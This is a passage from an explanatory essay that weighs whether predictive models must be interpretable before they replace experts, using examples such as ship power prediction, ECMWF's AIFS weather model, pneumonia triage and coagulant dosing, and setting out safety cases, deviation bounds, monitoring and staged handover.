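The binding rules in the table mostly concern people who use a model's output, while the guidance comes closer to covering inspection of the model itself. The experiments suggest that a person who checks single outputs is poorly placed to find a fault in the model. If so, the binding rules should be the ones that focus on inspecting it. The current arrangement is understandable, because a legislator can require a competent overseer for every kind of system but can't specify the right shape for a moisture curve, a mortality curve and a price curve.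 Only people in each field can do that, so a general law has to leave it to them, or to more specialised rules, to compare a model's curves with the expected shapes.

A shipowner's model for predicting engine power probably falls under none of these rules. The engineer who signs off its figures would still be subject to professional codes, such as those of the American Society of Civil Engineers and Engineers Europe, which require understanding but don't describe how to get it. The engineer could reasonably measure how accurate the human estimates were, as in medicines manufacturing; plot every input's effect, as in insurance; and give an independent colleague the power to object, as in banking. The engineer would also have to write down the expected curves before seeing the model's and test the reviewers with planted faults, neither of which these rules require.

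## Must a model be interpretable before it replaces an expert?

None of these rules bans a model merely because nobody can interpret it, and researchers disagree about whether high-stakes uses need such a ban. Much of the disagreement depends on how strict the requirement is. A strict requirement allows only models that are interpretable by design, while a looser one allows any model that somebody has inspected, even if the inspector could only query it and compare its answers with domain knowledge. Arguments against the strict requirement often don't apply to the looser one.

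### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known defence of the strict requirement. A separate explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model's predictions everywhere, people could use it and discard the model. Its reader can't tell where it is wrong. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS.

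Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset doesn't measure that gain.

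In most recent comparisons, readable models perform slightly worse than black-box models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three models of each kind on seven classification datasets, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds (1 is perfect). The best black box led on six datasets, by 0.004 to 0.064, and the best readable model led on the seventh by 0.001. The choice of readable model made a much larger difference. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358, while the best readable model scored 0.955 and the best black box 0.974. However, that readable model was the paper's own design, a neural network with an added component that separates its internal activity into features, and an engineer might find it harder to read than a formula.

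*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box would correctly rank about 17 more than the additive model. The study also built predictors from the black box's explanations alone, which were nearly as accurate as the black box. That weakens Rudin's argument about unfaithful explanations, but only on average, because an explanation can lose very little accuracy overall and still misdescribe the model for a small group, such as pneumonia patients with asthma.

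How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up also depends on the data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, but they stay competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. In the earthquake study described earlier, the additive model that had to respect the expected direction of every input was much less accurate than the best model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The methods that did best in regression, and so are reasonable to try first, were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, and additive models built from boosted trees. The study compared readable methods only with each other, so its results don't measure the gap to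 a black box.

A model can also be readable in principle but useless for inspection. Koike (2026, *BAM*) points out that the two-input terms of additive models often have contours too irregular for anyone to check against domain knowledge. Koike restricted each of these terms to a single smooth hump. On six benchmarks, the restricted model performed about as well as standard additive models and nearly as well as those with unrestricted two-input terms.

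Rudin's advice is therefore a good default. A team should train a readable model first and measure how much accuracy it loses, which will often be very little. But calling the trade-off a "myth" is too strong, and where the loss is large, requiring a readable model means accepting worse predictions. The argument that explanations must be wrong also doesn't apply to every way of inspecting an unreadable model. An engineer can plot a network's predicted power against speed, and the curve is exact for the conditions plotted because it shows the network's own output.

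### Validation instead of explanation

Medicine provides the strongest case against demanding explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on these drugs because patients who take them do better. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors badly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more breast tissue made cancer less likely to return, and they stopped only after clinical trials showed that it didn't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, although researchers usually had a plausible account of why each should work.

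If experts' theories are this unreliable, a model's agreement with them is weaker evidence than a measured result. A hospital that turns down the more accurate model because nobody can interpret it will also miss some diagnoses that the model would have caught. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, prefer thorough validation to a requirement that clinical models explain themselves. They object mainly to showing explanations to a doctor who is deciding about one patient, and they don't reject inspection. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor models for flaws and biases.

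In the pneumonia case, the model's records could not support a decision about whom to send home, but the model could properly have helped a hospital decide who needed more than the usual care. On this view, the remedy is to approve each model only for the decisions it has been tested on.

That is a good rule, but somebody still has to notice that the records don't support the decision. The pneumonia team noticed because one of its models had produced a readable rule about asthma. A hospital that looked only at the test results might have believed it had tested the model for the right purpose.

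The comparison with drugs is also weak because a clinical trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the drug, while a test on stored records measures only whether predictions match the outcomes of decisions made without the model. An opaque model would have evidence like aspirin's if it had improved patients' survival in a randomised trial, but not if it had a low test error alone. Changing a hospital's schedule for blood tests also doesn't change aspirin, but it may change the answers of a model that has learned from the schedule.

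*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand a model, make more accurate decisions with it and justify what they do. The chest X-ray experiment supports this only weakly, since explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased model.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, set out conditions under which a doctor may trust a model that nobody can follow. In their theory, *computational reliabilism*, people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the model:

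- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how somebody built it;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

Durán and Jongsma also object that explaining one algorithm with a second only moves the problem to the second, which nobody has shown to be transparent. This is a fair objection to heat maps and similar methods, but it doesn't apply to a short formula that a person can read or to a curve of the model's own predictions. They also seem inconsistent about transparency, since they first say that trust doesn't require it and later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

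The theory describes well how people come to trust instruments, but it helps least with a new model, which has no track record. A good record in one place also does not show that a model will be reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. An organisation deciding whether a model may take over a task therefore has to rely on the other kinds of evidence. One of these, expert judgement about what the model has learned, is a form of inspection.

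Durán and Jongsma don't claim that reliability is enough to act on. Suppose a reliable model detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both are putting safety first. They would therefore keep a doctor in charge of the decision. Their argument justifies trusting an opaque model as an adviser, but gives much less support to letting a model set a fuel order before anyone has looked at its figure.

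### Experts cannot fully explain themselves either

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that people hold models to a standard that no expert meets. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing an application but may have decided in the first few seconds because the applicant looked scruffy. People often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. They cite research in which prejudicial news coverage affected judges about as much as jurors, and they observe that appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. They think the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides, and that for most purposes it should be enough to learn which factors counted and how heavily.

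In a psychological study reported by Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that the double standard persists because people wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

Experts are also less accurate than their reputation suggests. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and in nearly all of them a formula did at least as well as the clinicians. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas and other mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%. The rules' advantage remained when the experts were more experienced, and experts did relatively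 worse when they had interviewed the person.

This is strong evidence for letting formulas take over many predictions, but much weaker evidence for letting opaque models do so, because most of the formulas were simple enough for anyone to read. Rudin could cite the same studies in support of interpretable models. The studies also measured average accuracy, so they provide little evidence about the rare case in which an expert notices that a sensor has failed.

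Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max on Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of reasons would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high. Investigators needed to know about the design, because only the design could be fixed. Nobody can rewire a pilot's brain, but engineers choose how to build their software and can change it, so they carry more responsibility for it. (The software followed rules that people wrote, so the example supports looking inside machines in general more than it supports reading neural networks.)

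Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are just as opaque as models but denies that this settles the question. Human judgement is opaque in ways that are fairly stable, similar from person to person and familiar from long experience. Models differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. When an engineer's estimate is wrong, other engineers will probably recognise the kind of mistake, but a network may predict less power in a stronger headwind, which no engineer would do. This seems the better reply, and it suggests that the double standard should lapse once people have watched a particular kind of model for long enough, in enough conditions, to know how it fails.

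### One error, repeated everywhere

Critics of opaque models also point out that experts make different mistakes, while a model repeats the same one wherever people use it. To see when this matters, suppose the engineer on each of 100 ships typically misjudges the power by 600 kW, too high or too low, independently of the other engineers. A model is wrong by only 200 kW, but in the same direction on every ship.

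Each ship gets a better estimate from the model. But an owner who buys fuel for the whole fleet cares about the average error, and the engineers' errors largely cancel out. If s is the typical size of one engineer's error, n the number of engineers and ρ the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With independent errors (ρ = 0), this is 60 kW, much lower than the model's 200 kW. But engineers learned from the same textbooks and colleagues, so their errors aren't independent. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the figure to 198 kW, about the same as the model's. Experts' errors can be highly correlated. For example, surgeons who performed radical mastectomies shared an error for decades.

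The objection therefore holds where losses add up across cases and experts err independently, but not where each case stands alone and the model is more accurate. A repeated error does leave a consistent pattern in the records, and engineers can correct it everywhere at once. But disagreement between two experts shows that a case is difficult, and a single model provides no such signal.

Zerilli and colleagues answer a related worry, that one algorithm can make decisions affecting millions of people. They reply that a supreme court does too, and that a wider impact just means higher stakes, which call for more transparency from any decision-maker. They are right up to a point, but they concede much of the worry. Supreme courts publish detailed reasons that lawyers everywhere can criticise. By the same standard, a model used on every ship in a fleet should face a tougher check than one engineer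 does.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the hardest case for anyone who thinks a model must be interpretable before it replaces an expert. Neural networks that nobody can interpret now produce forecasts that rival or beat those from physics-based models.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in stages. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF ran test versions four times a day from October 2023 and published the forecasts. By the time the system went into operation on 25 February 2025, it had produced roughly 2,000 global forecasts, each of which could soon be checked against the weather that followed. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks,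 and used about a thousandth of the energy. ECMWF describes the launch as the first time a global model of this kind joined the operational service of an international forecasting centre.

Despite daily checking, ECMWF did not correct a fault in the first operational version's rain and snow forecasts until it released a new version on 27 August, six months after the launch.

The networks' best-known weakness is in forecasting extremes. Lang and Magnusson (2025) observe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first generation of learned models tended to produce overly smooth forecasts. Training can cause this. Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability, and the wind will reach 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. A forecast of 20 for both towns is always wrong by 10, so its mean squared error is 100. A forecast that picks one town is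 perfect half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, so its mean squared error is 200. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore learn to predict 20 for both, a wind that neither town will get and that may be too weak to trigger a warning.

An *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts, avoids this because some members can place the storm at A and others at B. ECMWF put a 51-member ensemble version of AIFS into operation on 1 July 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% for this version too, though the model runs at a lower resolution than ECMWF's physics-based system.

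### Testing a weather network against physics

Meteorologists can still test a network whose workings they can't interpret. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, an earlier network, on situations unlike any in its training data. They started with the average atmosphere for a season. At each step they subtracted the change the network would make to this average on its own, so that the atmosphere stayed the same unless they disturbed it. They then added a local disturbance and watched it spread. Physical laws allow such a disturbance to travel only at certain speeds, but nothing in the training enforced this, so Hakim and Masanam expected an immediate response all over the globe.

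The response instead spread much as physics predicts in all four experiments:

- Weak, steady heating over the tropics produced the wind pattern that textbooks describe, followed by waves that travelled to higher latitudes.
- A disturbance over the North Pacific in winter grew into realistic storms with fronts.
- An area of low pressure with no wind around it drew air inwards. Over six hours the wind then turned until it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, as the Earth's rotation requires.
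- A weak low in the subtropical Atlantic faded if it began less than about 5 hectopascals below normal pressure, and a stronger one became a hurricane. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, the hurricane did not form.

The last result is especially convincing, because hurricanes get their energy from moisture and the researchers changed nothing else. The agreement was qualitative, though. Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively and didn't repeat them on a physics-based model. They also found abrupt jumps where the forecast switched between versions of the network trained for different time steps. Realistic behaviour in four idealised cases also doesn't show that the network predicts the strength of a record-breaking storm correctly.

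These tests are a form of inspection, so weather forecasting is a strong argument against requiring models to be interpretable by design, but not against inspecting them. It also shows that a long public record of forecasts can provide most of the evidence needed to trust a model.

ECMWF has also kept its older, physics-based model and runs AIFS beside it, so this is not quite a case of an opaque model replacing what came before. A forecaster who doubts AIFS can look at the physics-based forecast. AIFS also relies on the older model's work. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan explain in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that most learned weather systems depend on ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather for training and on its physics-based analysis for the starting point of each forecast.

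By late 2026, ECMWF was extending learned models to tasks for which this evidence is thinner. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a real-time trial of a system that forecasts directly from observations, without the usual analysis. If such a system went into operation, it would depend less on the physics-based model, but it would also be less likely to share that model's errors. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), from 4 December, announces experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. A year contains fewer than nine separate six-week periods, so a record of success will take much longer to build. ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) covers a prototype that forecasts the atmosphere and ocean surface together. It compares the prototype's hurricane forecasts with those of the physics-based system, and describes the relationships the prototype has learned as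 physically consistent.

### When the requirement should be strict

Weather services see the outcomes of enormous numbers of forecasts within days, whatever they predicted. Few other fields can do this. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one case in 1,000, an organisation needs about 3,000 outcomes (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hospital that treats 300 pneumonia patients a year would need ten years to collect that many, and it would never learn how the patients it admitted would have fared at home. The table compares four uses of a model on access to outcomes and the other conditions that matter most.

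| Use of the model | How soon people learn the outcome | What a bad error costs | How conditions change | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather for the coming days | Within days, worldwide | Usually little, but lives in a severe storm | Slowly, apart from extremes | Physics-based forecast |
| Power for a ship's next voyage | Within hours | Extra fuel or a late arrival | The hull gets fouled and routes change | The captain can slow down |
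| Which pneumonia patients to send home | Within weeks, but only for those sent home | A patient's life | Treatments and hospital habits change | A doctor, if still in practice |
| Engine for a new type of ship | After the ship is built | A ship that can't hold its course in a storm | The hull is new, so past records fit poorly | Almost none |

Seeing outcomes quickly helps only if somebody can act on them before the damage is done, so the harm each error causes matters as much as the speed. When conditions change often, a model's good record goes out of date, and it becomes more important to know which relationships the model relies on. A fallback has to be independent of the model and ready for use, so an engineer who hasn't estimated a ship's power for five years is a poor fallback.

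These conditions can set different requirements for the same model. An owner could reasonably use an opaque network to plan next week's voyage if it has predicted the ship's power well for a year, because the crew will discover a bad estimate within hours and can slow down. But if the owner used that network to choose the engine for a new type of ship, they would see only one outcome, years later, after paying for the engine. The owner should therefore insist on a readable model for choosing the engine, unless the readable model is clearly less accurate. Whichever model the owner uses, an engineer should check that the predicted power rises as it should with speed, draught and headwind.

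## What does a passed inspection allow in deployment?

Suppose the owner's network passes this check, and its predicted power rises as it should with speed, draught and headwind. The engineers still don't know whether its errors are small enough, whether the ship will stay within the conditions they checked, or whether anyone will notice when the hull fouls. A passed inspection should therefore allow a limited, monitored start, and how far the model's role grows should depend on evidence from use.

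### One claim in a safety case

Safety engineers bring different kinds of evidence together in a *safety case*. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Their method, developed at the University of York, has six stages. For the ship they might look like this:

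1. Scoping: the engineers decide which safety requirements depend on the model, for example that the ship must not run short of fuel.
2. Requirements: they turn this into something measurable, such as a limit on how far the model may underestimate the power for a voyage.
3. Data: they show that the records cover the conditions the ship will meet.
4. Training: they build the model and justify their choices.
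5. Verification: people independent of the developers test every requirement on data the developers never saw.
6. Deployment: they connect the model to the ship's systems, test the result and set up monitoring.

Inspection is mainly part of verification. It covers only the learned component, so the owner also needs a safety case for the rest of the system. For example, *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) builds a safety case for an artificial pancreas. A learned model predicts blood glucose and a separate algorithm controls the insulin, so even a perfect glucose prediction would not show that the insulin dose is safe.

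*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) identifies which claims explanations can support. Its example is a model that helps intensive-care doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator. Doctors who do this too early may have to reinsert the breathing tube, while waiting too long puts the patient at risk of infection and weaker breathing muscles.

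If doctors agree that the readings with the largest attributions matter for breathing unaided, the explanation supports the claim that the model has learned clinically sensible associations. Explanations can also support a claim of robustness, but only for one patient at a time. If changing a patient's breathing rate from 18 to 19 breaths a minute would flip the model's advice, the advice for that patient is fragile, but the advice for other patients may not be.

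An association can look sensible to a reviewer and still be the wrong one for a model to rely on. Doctors often reduce sedation once they plan to remove the breathing tube, so a model could learn that light sedation means a patient is ready. A doctor reviewing the attribution would probably approve, since alert patients do breathe better. But the model would partly be repeating decisions doctors had already made, and it would lose that signal if it made the decision in their place. The table applies this reasoning to the other claims a hospital would need.

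| Claim about the ventilator model | What an inspection contributes | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on clinically sensible associations | Direct support | Expectations written down beforehand |
| Small changes in readings don't flip its advice | Support for the patients examined | Tests on many patients |
| It is accurate enough | Almost nothing | Results on the hospital's own patients |
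| Staff use its advice well | Almost nothing | A trial with staff |
| It stays reliable | Nothing | Monitoring |

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful evidence but not enough to justify deployment. Worrying explanations also belong in the safety case. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) gives a simulated example in which staff log a finding from a sepsis model's attributions as a hazard. Someone must then control the hazard or justify accepting it.

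### How far can the model depart from a trusted one?

An engineer who inspects curves sees only the points on them. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a network that predicts a car's stopping distance passes at all but three of the tested combinations of temperature, humidity and rain. The testers must then gather more data to find where the unsafe regions begin and end. There could also be an unsafe region between two points that passed.

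Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose searching for the worst case directly. They compare the model f with a *reference model* f₀ that experts already trust, such as a long-used formula, a readable model that experts have checked, or an earlier version with a good record. They also define a *certification set* C, which contains every input the model might conceivably meet, however unlikely. The *maximum deviation* is the largest gap between the two models anywhere in that set:

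maximum deviation = max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

For ship power, D can simply be the difference in kilowatts, ignoring its sign.

Simple models make this search much easier. If the model and the reference are each a sum of separate curves, one per input, their difference is too. An engineer can then find the largest gap for each input separately and add the results. With five inputs at 100 values each, this takes 500 comparisons instead of ten billion.

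| Input | Furthest above the reference | Furthest below the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +300 kW at 19 knots | −100 kW at 8 knots |
| Draught | +150 kW at 12 metres | −50 kW at 7 metres |
| Headwind | +50 kW at 5 metres per second | −700 kW at 25 metres per second |
| Total | +500 kW | −850 kW |

The maximum deviation is 850 kW, for a lightly loaded ship sailing slowly into a gale. The engineer now knows which case to investigate, and that the headwind curve causes most of the gap. The shortcut assumes that every combination of the listed values can occur. If some combinations are physically impossible, the calculated maximum may be too high.

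Decision trees are also easy to compare, because an engineer can check them region by region. For random forests and boosted trees, Wei and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the deviation. They had no comparably efficient method for neural networks, so an engineer has to search for the largest deviation by querying the model. If the new model is opaque, a readable reference doesn't improve Wei and colleagues' guarantee for that search. This gives a more exact justification for Rudin's preference for readable models, since people can calculate those models' worst case.

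Wei and colleagues tried the method on models that predict income and mortgage approval, using a decision tree as the trusted reference and an additive model as the new one. On the income data, the search led to people who reported capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The additive model's curve was oddly low in that range, although people who report such losses usually have high incomes. This was probably a fault, and the search located it without anyone looking through the curves.

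The mortgage results show why a large deviation isn't always a fault. The new model gave some applicants a much better chance of approval than the tree did because they had requested preapproval, even though their debt payments exceeded 52% of their income. An expert might well prefer the tree's prediction for them. The new model seems more sensible in another group, where the tree gave every applicant a 65.2% chance but the new model gave much lower chances to those with low incomes and large debts.

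The experiments were case studies, so they don't show that models with smaller deviations cause fewer accidents. The result also depends on the trusted formula used as the reference. If that formula omits the effect of a fouled hull, a model that has the same omission will have a small deviation despite a serious fault.

### Limits and corrections before the model starts

The most basic control is a limit on permitted inputs, which stops people from using the model in conditions nobody has checked. Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight, so the car hands control back to the driver when the light falls below a set level. For a ship, separate limits on speed and draught may not be enough, because the ship may have sailed at 17 knots and at a draught of 12 metres but never both at once. The software should also check whether the records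 contain similar voyages.

Engineers can also require a direction of effect during training, for example that predicted power never falls as the headwind strengthens. This prevents the model from learning a reversed effect where data are sparse. But the requirement doesn't limit the size of a prediction. In Kumar's earthquake study, a rule forbade predicting sliding where groundwater was more than 5 metres deep. Even the additive model with a required direction for every input gave a 50.3% probability of sliding at a site with groundwater 5.003 metres deep. A separate line of code that overrides the model at such sites would enforce that rule more simply.

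Engineers can correct a faulty curve found during an inspection, but they need to test the model again because other faults may remain. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) reports a typical fault in an additive model, whose curve lowered the predicted risk of sliding where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep, although shallow groundwater should raise it. Even if engineers redrew that curve, a term for the combined effect of groundwater and shaking could still contain the same mistake.

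Kumar recommends that engineers train a model, use a solver to search for cases where it breaks a rule, and repeat the search after each correction. When Kumar required only that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk, the additive model satisfied that rule but still broke the other three, and its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 70.5%. Without the second search, an engineer might have thought the model was fixed.

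Retesting can be quick when a model is a sum of simple parts. Kumar checked each of 100 boosted trees separately and proved in 0.6 seconds that their combined predicted risk never fell as shaking increased. Checking the trees together took 480 seconds. Separate checks are enough because a sum of functions that never fall can't fall either. They can also wrongly flag a model, since one tree may fall while the others more than make up for it. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly splits the verification of additive models into a separate problem for each input.

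### Showing when the model is unsure

A prediction of 10,000 kW looks equally reliable in a calm harbour and in a gale. A *prediction interval* gives a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. One common method, split conformal prediction, uses the model's errors on voyages kept out of training. For 95% coverage with n such voyages, the engineer ranks the errors by size and takes the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 voyages, this is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 420 kW, the interval is 10,000 ± 420 kW.

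On average, at least 95% of such intervals will contain the true power if new voyages resemble the 99. But coverage can still be poor in rare conditions. If storms make up 5% of voyages, the intervals could contain the true power on 97% of calm voyages and only 57% of stormy ones, and still reach 95% overall. The engineer should therefore check storms separately and give them wider intervals if necessary.

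Referral addresses a different failure, in which the model answers a question it can't handle. The ship's software could send a voyage to an engineer when the inputs are outside the permitted limits or the interval is wider than 1,000 kW. Wei and colleagues suggest including referrals in the maximum deviation by giving each one a fixed penalty smaller than the worst possible error. Referral can't catch a mistake the model makes with confidence. For example, a model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death might not have referred patients with asthma.

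### Handing over in stages

Some faults appear only when a model runs on live data. For example, a wind sensor may report knots when the training data used metres per second. Running the model in parallel with the expert can reveal such faults before anyone depends on its output. The expert should estimate the power without seeing the model's figure, so that the two estimates are independent. ECMWF's test forecasts, which ran for sixteen months before launch, were a long trial of this kind.

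The trial also has to be long enough to compare the two fairly. Suppose the model's error is 50 kW smaller than the engineer's on average, with a standard deviation of 300 kW in the difference between voyages. A 95% confidence interval for the average difference will typically exclude zero only after about 140 voyages, because (1.96 × 300 / 50)² ≈ 138.

The owner could then hand the task over in stages and decide beforehand what would move the model back a stage.

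| Stage | Who sets the fuel order | What the owner needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | The engineer, without seeing the model's figure | Model errors no larger than the engineer's, in storms as well as calm weather |
| Joint use | The engineer, who estimates first and then sees the model's figure | Evidence that the engineer's changes rarely improve on the model |
| Limited takeover | The model, in common conditions only | A year of stable errors and a fallback that still works |
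| Wider takeover | The model, in all the conditions the engineers have checked | Continued monitoring |

Running a model in parallel with an expert is less informative when the output changes what happens next. If an engineer and a model both predict a ship's power, measuring the power shows which was closer. But if a water-treatment plant adds the operator's dose of a chemical, no one can observe how the water would have turned out with the model's dose. Staff can learn that only by using the model's doses, so they should start with small departures from the operator's usual dose.

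### Monitoring and inspecting again

*Drift monitoring* is meant to detect the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking that inputs stay close to the training data and logging erroneous outputs. Input checks work immediately, but they would miss a fouled hull, because the ship would need more power while its speed, draught and wind readings still looked normal. The engineer therefore also has to track the size and direction of the errors. If single errors have a standard deviation of 200 kW, the average of 50 has a standard error of about 28 kW, so an average underestimate of more than 85 kW, or three standard errors, would be a good reason to investigate.

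Users may not notice a decline by themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that reached an AUC of only 0.63 when researchers tested it independently, where 0.5 is guessing. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Somebody must also act on an alarm. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems in which monitoring prompts an update of the evidence and a new safety evaluation. (Annex 22, the draft for medicines, avoids part of the problem by requiring models to stay fixed while in use.)

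If the owner retrains the network to allow for fouling, the old inspection does not cover the new version, which may have the same test error but a different headwind curve. Hawkins and colleagues require the deployment stage to be repeated for every update, and Jia and colleagues advise generating new explanations. An engineer can measure the maximum deviation from the previous version and start with the conditions in which the update changed the predictions most. The engineer should still repeat the original checks, because both versions may share a fault.

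### Experts who no longer practise

Several of these controls return the task to a person, so they depend on that person's skill. The best recent evidence on whether that skill declines when people use AI routinely comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called polyps and software can highlight possible ones on the screen. Sánchez describes a Polish study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study compared periods before and after the change, so something else, such as a different mix of patients, may explain part of the fall.

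A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
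| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. However, the trial can't rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in odds runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A 24% fall would lower their rate from 28.3% to about 23%. Many of the doctors also used the software for only about 100 colonoscopies, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer afterwards.

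Sánchez's review, published four months after this trial, treats the Polish study as the only direct evidence. Together, the two studies make loss of skill a plausible risk of unknown size. They may understate the risk when a model replaces an expert, because these doctors kept performing colonoscopies. An engineer who stops estimating power gets no practice, and one who handles only referrals practises only on unusual voyages.

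The claim that an engineer can take over from the model therefore needs evidence too. Hawkins and colleagues account for human oversight and fallback when they decide how much safety depends on the model. The random sample of independent estimates suggested earlier can also test whether an engineer can still take over. If the engineer's errors have grown too large, the owner should either arrange more practice, or stop counting the engineer as a safeguard and restrict the model accordingly.

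### A water-treatment plant in 2025

Drinking-water plants add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that filters can remove them. Huang, Chen and colleagues write in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* that the dose usually depends on operators' subjective judgement, and that most machine-learning solutions learn from those judgements, which vary between operators. A model trained this way can have a low test error because it predicts what operators would do, even if another dose would clean the water better.

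Operators at the plant in Drayton Valley, Canada, used to adjust the coagulant dose by hand. RL Core's software now sets it automatically, within limits that the operators manage. The company's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports that, compared with operators' dosing in 2025, chemical costs fell by 13% and the average time to respond to changes in the water fell from 12 hours to one.

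These figures come from the vendor and measure cost and speed rather than water quality, which RL Core says remained high. The saving also depends on whether the software and the operators faced similar raw water. RL Core describes the limits as the safeguard and reports no inspection of how the software had learned to relate raw water to dose. Limits prevent extreme doses, but not a consistent mistake within the permitted range. If the operators allow 20 to 40 milligrams per litre, the software can still add 22 when the water needs 35.

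RL Core builds its software with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Hawkins and colleagues wrote their method mainly for models trained on stored, labelled examples, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. An inspector at Drayton Valley could start with a simpler test by feeding the software recorded water readings, raising the cloudiness values in small steps, and checking that the dose changes as the operators expect.

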